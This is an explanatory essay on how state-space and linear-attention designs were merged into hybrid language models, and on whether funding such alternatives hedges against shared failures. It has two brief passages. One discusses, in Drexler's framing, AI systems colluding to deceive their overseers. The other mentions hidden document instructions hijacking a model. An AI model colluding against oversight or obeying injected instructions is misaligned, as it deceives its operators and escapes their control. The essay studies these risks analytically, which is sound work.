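# How alternatives to the transformer were merged into leading AI models

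## Funding other architectures as a hedge, and the independence it needs

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all leading language models. Its central operation, attention, compares each piece of a text with the pieces before it, so the computation it needs grows steeply as texts get longer. Researchers have proposed replacements for attention that need less computation, chiefly state-space models and linear attention. As of late 2026, these alternatives mostly appear as layers inside large models that also keep some attention, including AI21's Jamba, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

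If all leading AI systems share a design, they may share its flaws, so a funder concerned about AI safety might pay for alternatives as a hedge. But an alternative that succeeds tends to attract the companies behind the leading systems, and once they adopt it, their systems may have much in common with the alternative.

### How a language model processes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each adjust them. From the result, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A transformer alternates layers that move information between tokens with layers that process each token separately. A "sequence layer" is any layer that moves information between tokens, whatever mechanism it uses.

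In full attention, the standard mechanism, the layer computes three vectors for each token. The query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what information the position offers to others, and the value carries the information itself. The layer multiplies a token's query by the key of every earlier token to get a score for each. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the average of the values under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues gave the standard formula in 2017:

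Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d.

The most compute-intensive part is QKᵀ, which holds one score for every pair of tokens. Four tokens give 16 scores and eight give 64, as *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* illustrates. Language models skip comparisons with later tokens, which removes nearly half of the work, but doubling the text still takes about four times as much computation.

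Transformers also need a lot of memory to process long texts. A model generates text one token at a time, and the serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of one million tokens, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts the cache at roughly 320 gigabytes, or about 320 kilobytes per token. Most single processors cannot hold a cache that large.

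A recurrent layer avoids both costs. It keeps a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size, and updates it at each token. Linear attention shows how this can work. Without the softmax, the output for token t is just a sum over earlier tokens i of (qₜ · kᵢ)vᵢ, and ordinary algebra lets the query move outside the sum:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

The table S stays the same size however long the text is, so the work per token is constant and the total work grows in proportion to the text's length. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a similar update derived from the mathematics of linear dynamical systems. But a memory of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some form of attention. A layer ratio of 3:1 means three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

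A model's knowledge comes from training, not from these formulas. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with example answers, human or automated preferences between answers, and rewards for completing tasks. Two models with different sequence layers can therefore have nearly identical training.

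### The case for paying for different designs

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes algorithmic monoculture as the tendency of models with the same components to fail on the same inputs. In one of its examples, a person applies to several banks for a loan. If all the banks use similar models, an applicant mistakenly rejected by one may be rejected by all of them.

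Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, applies a similar worry to architecture. AI developers now use the transformer for text, images and sound, which Seol attributes largely to hardware, since the dominant processors happen to suit the transformer's arithmetic. Much of Seol's case rests on a comparison with the brain, whose regions differ in structure, but this is weak evidence about what AI systems need. The hedge requires only that some serious flaws come from the shared design and that a different design would lack them.

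Where that holds, a second kind of system could take over if developers found a dangerous flaw in the first, or it could check the first system's work. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, Eric Drexler extends the idea of checking to systems that might deliberately deceive their operators. He argues that similarity, shared histories and free communication help AI systems collude, while diversity, conflicting objectives and restricted communication hinder them. A single honest critic might be enough to expose a deception. The usual reply is that systems much more capable than their overseers could find a way to cooperate that the overseers had not foreseen, whatever their internal differences, if cooperation served each of them better. Using different architectures does little to answer that reply and is more plausible as protection against accidental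 failures.

At least one public body already funds new architectures, though for another reason. In May 2026, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, opened a contest worth €125 million over 24 months (SPRIND, 2026). Up to ten teams can receive €3 million each in the first stage, up to six €8 million each in the second, and up to three €15.5 million each in the last. The rules exclude incremental improvements to existing architectures. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* lists state-space models and diffusion language models among its examples of what the agency wants.

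SPRIND says *Next Frontier AI* is meant to make Europe more competitive and less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. The agency selects teams for technical novelty and a route to market. A team could meet both criteria with a new sequence layer while training on the same web text as everyone else and using a rival's model as its teacher. Funding that team might be a poor hedge, even if it became an excellent company.

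### Putting numbers on independence

Two systems are independent here to the extent that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. If each fails on 10% of cases and their failures are fully independent, both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases.

To measure a departure from this, count each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and let p be the failure rate. The covariance of the two systems' failures is the probability that both fail, minus p². Dividing it by p(1−p), the variance of each system's result, gives the error correlation ρ (rho). Rearranging:

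P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

At p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the general version, for unequal failure rates, to grade how far one AI system can audit another. At a correlation of 1, the auditor adds nothing because it misses exactly what the first system missed.

A second formula covers larger groups. The average of n correlated results varies more than the average of n independent ones, so one can ask how many independent systems would give an equally steady average. The answer is the effective number:

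n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of systems is worth more than two.

| Error correlation ρ | Two systems both fail (each fails on 10%) | Second fails, given that the first has | Effective number out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

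The row for 0.68 comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of small language models answered questions with two options. Errors between copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, ten forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated betting market, going from five copies to forty did not improve accuracy.

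Both formulas use correlations between pairs of systems, which don't determine how often three or more systems all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail on 10% of cases and every pair fails together on exactly 1%, so that all the correlations are zero. The three might never all fail at once, or they might all fail on the same 1% of cases, whereas full independence would give 0.1%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that such a gap arises in practice. In that study, 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model predicted roughly 2% from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so it is uncertain. Still, a funder who fears one flaw across the whole industry cares most about how often every system fails at once, which an average correlation can hide.

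A simple model from reliability engineering, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt to AI, explains how this happens. Some failures come from a shared component and affect every system that contains it, while the rest affect each system separately. If the shared component causes failure on 5% of cases, and each system fails on 10% in all, then adding more systems of the same kind lowers the rate at which they all fail together towards 5%, but never below it. Pairing the first system with one that also fails on 10% of cases, but independently, lowers the rate to 1%. On these numbers, adding one independent system reduces joint failures more than adding any number of similar ones, which is the strongest quantitative argument for funding a different architecture.

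Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the model is optimistic in setting the correlation to zero for systems that share no component. Unrelated systems may get the same problems wrong simply because those problems are hard.

### Separate teams, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently.

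*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to process simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random cases and checked their answers against those of a heavily tested reference program.

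The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the test statistic the researchers report implies about 126 if failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which produces errors when numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

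The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult without copying each other. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small application and showed that the usual theory could overstate the reliability of N-version systems, not that the method was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of one program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

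Knight and Leveson's comparison with hardware is the useful part for a funder. Hardware designers look for ways components could fail together and change the designs to prevent those failures, rather than counting on separate teams to produce different faults by chance.

### Where two AI systems can share a cause of failure

Doing the same for AI requires an inventory. Architecture is one entry in it.

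| Shared element | How it can make both systems fail |
|---|---|
| Sequence layer | A limit of the mechanism, such as detail lost from a recurrent state, affects every model that relies on it. |
| Pretraining data | Errors and gaps in the text reach every model that learns from it. |
| Starting weights | A model that begins from another model's weights begins with its mistakes too. |
| Teacher model | In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's outputs, wrong answers included. |
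| Post-training method | The same preferences and rewards can push different models towards the same bad habits. |
| Software | A bug in common training, serving or tool-connection code affects everything that runs on it. |
| Developer | The same people choose the data, the tests and the safety rules, and overlook the same things. |

Data may be the hardest of these to escape. Cohen and colleagues analyse a case in which a rare group is missing from the training sample. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population and the sample has a thousand members, the chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is about 37%. Every model that learns from a sample like this lacks the evidence it needs to treat the group correctly. Their proof uses a deliberately simple worst case, but within that case it covers any sufficiently accurate learning algorithm, so reducing the risk takes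 more independent data rather than a cleverer architecture.

Post-training may also make models' errors more alike. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, Begin and colleagues found that preference optimisation, a common post-training step, raised the error correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80. Because the study compared copies of one model, it is only indirect evidence that a shared method would make two different models fail alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that differences in provider, architecture or size do not guarantee independent failures.

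The value of the hedge depends on where a feared flaw comes from. A purely recurrent model may be free of a flaw that lies in attention itself, but changing the sequence layer does not remove the cause of a flaw that comes from the internet's text or from rewards that a model can earn by cheating. Developers often keep their data and teacher models secret, which makes the inventory hard to complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander sensibly hold that "unknown is not independent", so under their rule an auditor whose components are undisclosed cannot receive a high grade for independence.

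### Three routes of absorption

Here, an incumbent is a developer that already trains and serves large transformer-based models. Absorption is an incumbent's use of ideas from an alternative architecture within its existing data, training and serving pipeline. It can happen in three ways, which weaken a hedge to different degrees.

When researchers publish a new layer, an incumbent's engineers can build it into their next model and pretrain that model from scratch. The sequence layers change, though only partly in a hybrid that keeps some attention, while the data, post-training, most of the software and the developer stay the same. The inventors can still build something separate, but they now compete with a much larger company that uses their idea.

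An incumbent, or anyone else with access to the weights, can also convert a trained transformer by replacing some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones and training the result until it behaves like the original. This costs far less than pretraining because most of the knowledge is already in the weights. However, it provides the least independence of the three options, because the new model starts from the original's weights and usually has the original as its teacher. It can therefore retain errors from the original even if its architecture is very different.

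Finally, an incumbent can buy the company or hire the team. The design may survive intact and even get more computing power than its inventors could have afforded, but there is no longer a separate developer that chooses its own data and tests and can carry on if the incumbent loses interest. A grant gives a funder little say in this. SPRIND's money, for instance, is equity-free, so it gives the agency no shareholder vote if a larger company later offers to buy one of the winning teams.

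## Mamba and Jamba: the first state-space hybrid in production

In March 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, the first production-grade language model to mix attention with Mamba, a state-space model then less than four months old. By the end of 2025 the press was reporting that Nvidia might buy AI21. Other developers could also copy Jamba's design. What a developer would gain by copying the design or buying the company depends on what Jamba's recurrent layers compute and why AI21 kept some attention.

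### From softmax attention to a running state

Written out for a single token t, full attention is a fraction:

outputₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) vᵢ ÷ Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d)

Both sums run over every token i up to and including t. The softmax's exponential acts on the query and key jointly, so the layer cannot compute any part of either sum before it has the query, and it therefore has to keep every key.

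Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, swapped the exponential for a product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ (phi) is a simple function that makes every entry of a vector positive. Each term in the top half of the fraction is then vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ, which is a table of numbers, multiplied by φ(qₜ). As in the simpler case without φ, the query then moves outside the sum:

Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀφ(qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ) = Sₜφ(qₜ)

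The bottom half works the same way, with a vector zₜ in place of the table. Neither Sₜ nor zₜ involves the query, so the layer can build both up one token at a time:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

outputₜ = Sₜφ(qₜ) ÷ (zₜ·φ(qₜ))

Many later designs drop φ and the division, which leaves the shorter update introduced earlier, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

The reordering doesn't change the layer's output, but replacing the exponential with φ does, because a φ that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many entries. In exchange, the layer saves memory on all but short sequences. If keys and values have 128 entries each, S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A KV cache stores 256 numbers per token for the same key and value, so it takes up more space than S after 64 tokens.

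Items stored in a table of fixed size can interfere with one another. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and the layer uses the shorter update. The first token stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and the second stores 7 under (0, 1), so S is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. A third token then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8) to S, making it (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11 because the first and third keys overlap. At most d keys with d entries can all be at right angles to one another, so a layer can store at most d items without any interference. Full attention keeps the three items separate, and a sufficiently large query in the direction (1, 0) puts almost all of the weight on the first. Later layers based on the delta rule, including those in Alibaba's Qwen models, reduce the interference by correcting what the table already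 holds.

### Mamba's selective update

State-space models come from the equations that engineers use for systems that change continuously over time. In these equations, a hidden state h changes according to its own dynamics (A) and an input x (through B), and produces an output y (through C). Dividing time into steps of length Δ, one per token, turns the equations into a recurrent layer. In the state-space language models that preceded Mamba, A, B, C and Δ were the same for every token, so the layer's memory faded by the same amount whether the token was a comma or a surname.

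Albert Gu and Tri Dao removed that restriction in *Mamba*, published in December 2023. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update as follows:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is one entry of the token's vector, and each entry has its own small state, with 16 numbers in Gu and Dao's usual settings. A is learned in training and then fixed. "Selective" means that the layer computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token. Bₜ controls what the token writes to the state, and Cₜ controls what it reads. Δₜ acts as a gate that sets how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much of the new input it adds. If A = −1 and Δₜ is 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of the old state and multiplies the new input by 0.01, so the token barely changes the state. If Δₜ is 3, the layer keeps about 5% of the old state and multiplies the input by 3, so the current token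 almost replaces what was stored.

Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step needed the result of the one before it. Mamba can compute many steps in parallel because its update is linear in the state h, with the form h → ah + b. Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) has the same effect as the single update (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). A processor can therefore merge neighbouring pairs of updates simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, and get through a million tokens in about 20 rounds.

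Gu and Dao wanted Mamba to replace the transformer outright as a general backbone for language, sound and genetic sequences. Their network had no attention and no separate layers for processing each token. They reported that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers of twice its size and generated text up to five times as fast. They also tried alternating Mamba with attention. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this mixture predicted text only slightly better than pure Mamba. Such a small gain gave developers little reason to keep attention.

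### Two ways to compute the same layer

Dao and Gu's follow-up of May 2024, *Transformers are SSMs*, tied the state-space model back to linear attention. Their new layer, Mamba-2, restricts the decay: within each head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer), a single number αₜ between 0 and 1 shrinks the whole state. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, set out the resulting update:

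hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

Writing out the third state in full gives

h₃ = α₃α₂Δ₁B₁x₁ + α₃Δ₂B₂x₂ + Δ₃B₃x₃

and reading it with C₃ gives an output that follows a general pattern:

yₜ = Σᵢ (αᵢ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ)(Cₜ·Bᵢ) Δᵢxᵢ

This is attention without the softmax. C is the query, B the key and Δx the value, while the product of the α terms reduces the weight of tokens further back. If every α equals 1, this becomes the shorter form of linear attention. One can compute the same output either by filling in a table of scores for all pairs of tokens, as in a transformer, or by carrying a state forward, as in a recurrent network. Despite the paper's title, the equivalence doesn't extend to the softmax attention in ordinary transformers.

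Graphics processors have special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, but the original Mamba made little use of them. Mamba-2 uses them by combining the two methods. It splits the text into blocks, computes the score table within each block, and passes a state from one block to the next. The total work still grows in proportion to the text's length, but most of it is now table multiplication, which the hardware does fastest. Dao and Gu reported that the new layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original and allowed a much larger state.

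It also made the layer easy to insert into a transformer. A Mamba-2 layer takes in one vector per token and returns one of the same size, as attention does, so an engineer can replace an attention layer with a Mamba-2 layer without changing the rest of the network. It also has heads, and Dao and Gu arranged its calculations so that the usual methods of splitting a transformer across many processors would also work for it. Within six months of proposing Mamba as a replacement for the transformer, they had published tests of models that mixed the two kinds of layer, and the best had attention in roughly a tenth of the layers.

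### What a fixed state loses

To repeat back any string of a given length, a recurrent model needs a different state for each possible string. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, and there are Dⁿ strings of n characters from an alphabet of D, so b must be at least n log₂ D. A model with a state of fixed size therefore can't repeat back every string beyond a certain length.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit and showed that, by contrast, a transformer with only two layers can copy strings exponentially longer than its own size. It finds where the last few characters occurred earlier and outputs whatever came next. The researchers then trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings. The transformers learned from far fewer examples than the recurrent models did, and were better at copying strings longer than those in training.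 The researchers also gave existing language models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for the number of one person on it. Once the list reached about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion.

The counting argument cannot fully explain that last result. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, so 70 of them contain about 2,300. The state of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba holds about 5 million numbers, or more than 80 million bits at 16 bits each. No trained network uses every bit perfectly, but that is more than 30,000 times what the phone numbers require.

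In June 2024, Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, published a larger comparison, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture better than most. The pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but fell behind on phonebook lookups and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the prompt included five worked examples. The team also built a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer: 43% of its layers were Mamba-2, 7% were attention, and the other half processed each token separately. This hybrid outscored the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast. The results gave Nvidia in-house evidence for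 the hybrids it later built.

Waleffe and colleagues also found that Mamba did badly at phonebook lookup even when the prompt gave the name before the phonebook. This was odd because a person searching a directory for one name doesn't need to remember the other entries, and Mamba's gates should in principle let it ignore them too.

In October 2026 Yarden and colleagues traced where the shortcut fails. They tested two Mamba-2 models, the 8-billion-parameter one from Waleffe's study and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. Each prompt named a person and then listed the phonebook. In a second version, they marked that person's entry by putting a single word in front of it. On long phonebooks, that word more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

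The researchers then recorded the gate values for the ten or so tokens of the target number in the marked version and substituted them as the model read the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level, and the reverse substitution lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates on the right tokens by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%, so the state had room for the number, but the model had trouble writing it there.

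They propose a cause that follows from the update rule. Δₜ depends only on the current token's vector in the current layer, so the gate can open on the right entry only if that vector already contains some trace of the fact that this is the person the prompt asked about. The vector picks up such traces gradually, as earlier layers mix information between tokens. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the token vectors, the classifiers could tell target from distractor within one or two layers if the word was there, but only after nearly ten if it wasn't. The gates took longer still to distinguish them. Since the state updates that mattered most for the answer were in the early and middle layers, many of those layers failed to store the right entry.

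Attention avoids this because every entry stays in the cache, so the model can postpone the choice. But the study covered only two models and an artificial task, and its interventions relied on knowing the answer's position in advance. It suggests that better training or wiring could reduce the retrieval weakness of today's Mamba models without a larger state, but neither would remove the limit on copying arbitrary text of any length.

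Mamba-3 (Lahoti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Some tasks require a model to update a small piece of information with every token, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Mamba-2's decay can shrink the stored state but cannot reverse its direction. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of numbers in the state by an angle computed from the current token. If each 1 rotates a pair by 180 degrees and each 0 does not rotate it, the pair's final direction shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

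Liang and Song tested this on a scale where guessing scores about zero. On the odd-or-even task, Mamba-2 scored 3.9%, Mamba-3 scored 100%, and a version of Mamba-3 with fixed angles scored 4.1%, so the angle has to depend on the input. The benefit was smaller in ordinary language modelling, where they trained models with and without rotation on 100 billion tokens. At 187 million parameters, the two scored about the same on a set of long-text tasks (9.5 with rotation, 9.8 without). At 444 million, rotation raised the average from 10.6 to 13.2, although it slightly lowered scores on the two synthetic tasks in the set. These results don't suggest that rotation lets a model do without attention, but the models were too small to settle the question.

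### How AI21 built Jamba

Jamba predates Mamba-2 and the studies by Waleffe and Yarden, so AI21 had to find out for itself how much attention to keep. Results from earlier hybrids were not encouraging. The best-known one of comparable size, StripedHyena, had 7 billion parameters and trailed Mistral AI's transformer, Mistral 7B.

Lieber and colleagues describe a model with 32 layers in four identical blocks. Each block has one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. A network that processes each token separately follows each layer, and in every second layer this network is a mixture of experts, with 16 parallel subnetworks and a small router that picks two for each token. Jamba therefore uses only about 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters on any one token. Mixture of experts is a way of saving computation that does not depend on Mamba and that many transformers also use. AI21 checked that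 the two worked together.

AI21 chose the ratio through ablations, experiments that change one part of a design and retrain the model to measure the effect. The researchers trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. On a summary of several standard benchmarks, the attention-only model scored 36.4, the pure Mamba model 36.1, and the 3:1 and 7:1 hybrids both 37.2. Because the two hybrids performed almost identically, AI21 chose the 7:1 version, which had less attention and so needed less compute to run. In a second round, with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, attention scored 36.1, Mamba 35.3 and the 7:1 hybrid 36.6.

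Those differences are small, and a developer could reasonably have shrugged and shipped the pure Mamba. Three other tests made the stronger case for attention:

| Model (1.3 billion parameters) | IMDB film reviews | QuAC questions | NarrativeQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba only | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

In the film-review test, the prompt contained a few reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new one for the model to label. Pure Mamba often replied with "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". It may well have identified the sentiment correctly, so its score of 48.8 partly reflects a failure to copy the examples' format. *Jamba* suggests that Mamba had trouble with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

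Research on transformers had linked the ability to learn from examples in the prompt to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Jelassi's copying transformer uses a similar method. Lieber and colleagues found 12 induction heads across the three attention layers of a small hybrid. In one example they plotted, the attention just before the answer fell mainly on the labels of the earlier reviews. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they didn't remove the heads to see whether the ability disappeared.

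If they are right, Jamba may be a weaker diversity hedge than its layer count suggests. Seven-eighths of its sequence layers are not attention, but it seems to rely on the remaining eighth for the same copying operation that transformers use. A flaw in that operation, such as one that lets instructions hidden in a document take over the model's behaviour, could well carry over to Jamba.

When AI21 scaled Jamba up to full size, some values inside the Mamba layers grew very large and the training error jumped. AI21 fixed this by rescaling those values at each step with a standard technique called RMSNorm. The team also found that Jamba did not need the explicit position signals that large transformers use to track word order, probably because its recurrent Mamba layers already read tokens in order.

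The finished model performed about as well as Mixtral, Mistral AI's mixture-of-experts transformer of similar size, though the paper's word "comparable" is a little generous. Jamba scored slightly higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (87.1 to 86.7), but lower on MMLU (67.4 to 70.6) and on a programming test (29.3 to 34.8). On five sets of questions about long documents, it scored higher on three and lower on two, and the averages were nearly identical. Jamba was clearly faster, producing output at three times Mixtral's speed with texts of 128,000 tokens on four processors. The two models were also trained on different data, so only the ablations provide much evidence about the architecture itself.

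### The memory saving, worked through

The other advantage was memory, and the arithmetic is short. Take a transformer with 32 attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, which stores its numbers in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. For every token, one layer stores

8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes

or 4 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). Thirty-two layers need 128 KiB per token. A text of 262,144 tokens, usually rounded to "256K", needs

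262,144 × 128 KiB = 32 GiB

of cache. Keep only 4 of the attention layers, as Jamba does, and the figure per token drops to 16 KiB and the total to 4 GiB. These match the figures that Lieber and colleagues report for Mixtral and Jamba at that length. The same comparison lists 128 GB for the smallest Llama 2, an older transformer from Meta with 32 key-value heads per layer instead of 8. Transformer developers had therefore already cut the cache by a factor of four without touching the softmax, by letting several queries share one set of keys and values. Jamba uses this technique too and gains another factor of eight.

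The 28 Mamba layers add very little memory. At Jamba's width of 4,096 numbers per token and Mamba's usual settings, each layer's state holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. All 28 together take 7 MiB in 16-bit form, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. The attention layers they replaced would have needed 28 GiB for the long text, about 4,000 times as much. This difference accounts for the memory saving and roughly indicates how heavily the recurrent layers must compress the text.

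AI21 could run Jamba on texts of up to 140,000 tokens on a single 80 GB processor, with the model's weights stored in 8 bits. This was about twice the limit for Mixtral and seven times the limit for the largest Llama 2.

AI21 scaled up the design within five months. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes a large version with 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active for each token. It can handle 256K tokens on one machine with eight 80 GB processors, partly because of a new method of compressing the weights. AI21 tried Mamba-2 for this model but kept the original Mamba layer because it worked better with attention, possibly because Mamba-2's larger state adds less when attention layers can already access the whole text. AI21 released versions 1.6 and 1.7 in 2025, as well as a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters.

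### What became of AI21

In 2024, AI21 looked promising to a funder who wanted variety, for reasons that had little to do with Mamba. It used its own training software to train Jamba on its own collection of web pages, books and code, and its own staff chose the tests. The web text surely overlapped with everyone else's, but few developers outside the United States and China controlled so much of the process.

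Amnon Shashua, who also founded the driver-assistance firm Mobileye, started the company in 2017 with Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor, and Ori Goshen, an entrepreneur. In 2023 it raised $155 million and then another $53 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Google and Nvidia, two of the companies best placed to absorb its ideas, were among its investors before Jamba existed.

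Reports appeared in late 2025 that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21. Calcalist put the price at $2 billion to $3 billion. Shashua confirmed in January 2026 that AI21 was talking to Nvidia and others, although Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026) notes that the company had earlier denied discussing a sale to Nvidia. By April the talks had failed, and AI21 was negotiating with Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI.

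That sale did not happen either, at least not in the form investors had hoped for. On 18 May 2026 AI21 told staff it would shrink from about 180 people to about 70. According to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff after sale talks collapse*, the company also stopped selling its language models separately because they did not bring in enough revenue. It would focus on Maestro, software that finds the combination of models and tools that does a task most reliably for the money. Nebius signed up as a Maestro customer and partner.

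Accounts of the Nebius agreement differ. AI21 calls it a commercial partnership and denies that anyone has bought the company. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites unnamed sources who said Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team, much of which would move into Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. The newspaper also reported that AI21 was halting development of Jamba. The published weights remain available, but AI21 no longer retrains the models on new data or looks for their faults.

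The case therefore fits none of the three routes of absorption neatly. The design spread through publication, most clearly to Nvidia's hybrids. But no incumbent took over AI21's model line, and the company stopped working on it because selling models did not pay. Calcalist cites industry estimates that annual revenue stayed below $50 million for several years, and blames both the cost of competing with much larger companies and AI21's decision to run several product lines at once. A better sequence layer does little about either problem. AI21 may also have struggled to charge for Jamba's efficiency after publishing the recipe and the weights, though none of the reports gives this as a cause.

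It is unclear how much money AI21 raised. Orbach (2026), in a Hebrew report headlined *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of the Staff*, puts the total at about $636 million, including a $300 million round with Google, Intel and Nvidia. But Calcalist, for which Orbach also writes, had reported two months earlier that a planned $300 million from Google and Nvidia never arrived. Without that round, the total would be $336 million, still about ten times the €26.5 million a team could win by completing all three stages of SPRIND's contest. A grant of that size could pay for research and a modest model, but AI21's experience suggests that it would not sustain an independent developer for long without customers or further investors.

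Shashua decided to leave AI21 and its board in July, Calcalist reported in *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. Shoham and Goshen were still running the company in November 2026, when Gilad (2026) interviewed them for Globes in *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour*. By then AI21 had changed its business focus four times and had a new product that Nvidia had welcomed.

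## Nemotron-H to Nemotron 3: Nvidia's hybrid models

By the time AI21 stopped developing Jamba, Nvidia had been releasing Mamba hybrids for a year. Nvidia, which supplies most of the processors used to train and run AI models, also trains language models and publishes their weights. Its earlier large models, such as Nemotron-4-340B, were transformers. To adopt Mamba, it built Mamba-2 layers into new models and pretrained them from scratch.

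Nvidia chose the hybrid design to make text generation more efficient. Reasoning models give better answers when they first write out long chains of thought. *Nemotron-H* (2025) argues that attention can limit how intelligent these models are in practice, because it needs more computation for each new token as the text grows. When Nvidia (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family that December, it again stressed speed, and also cited support for texts of up to a million tokens and for software agents that use tools over many steps.

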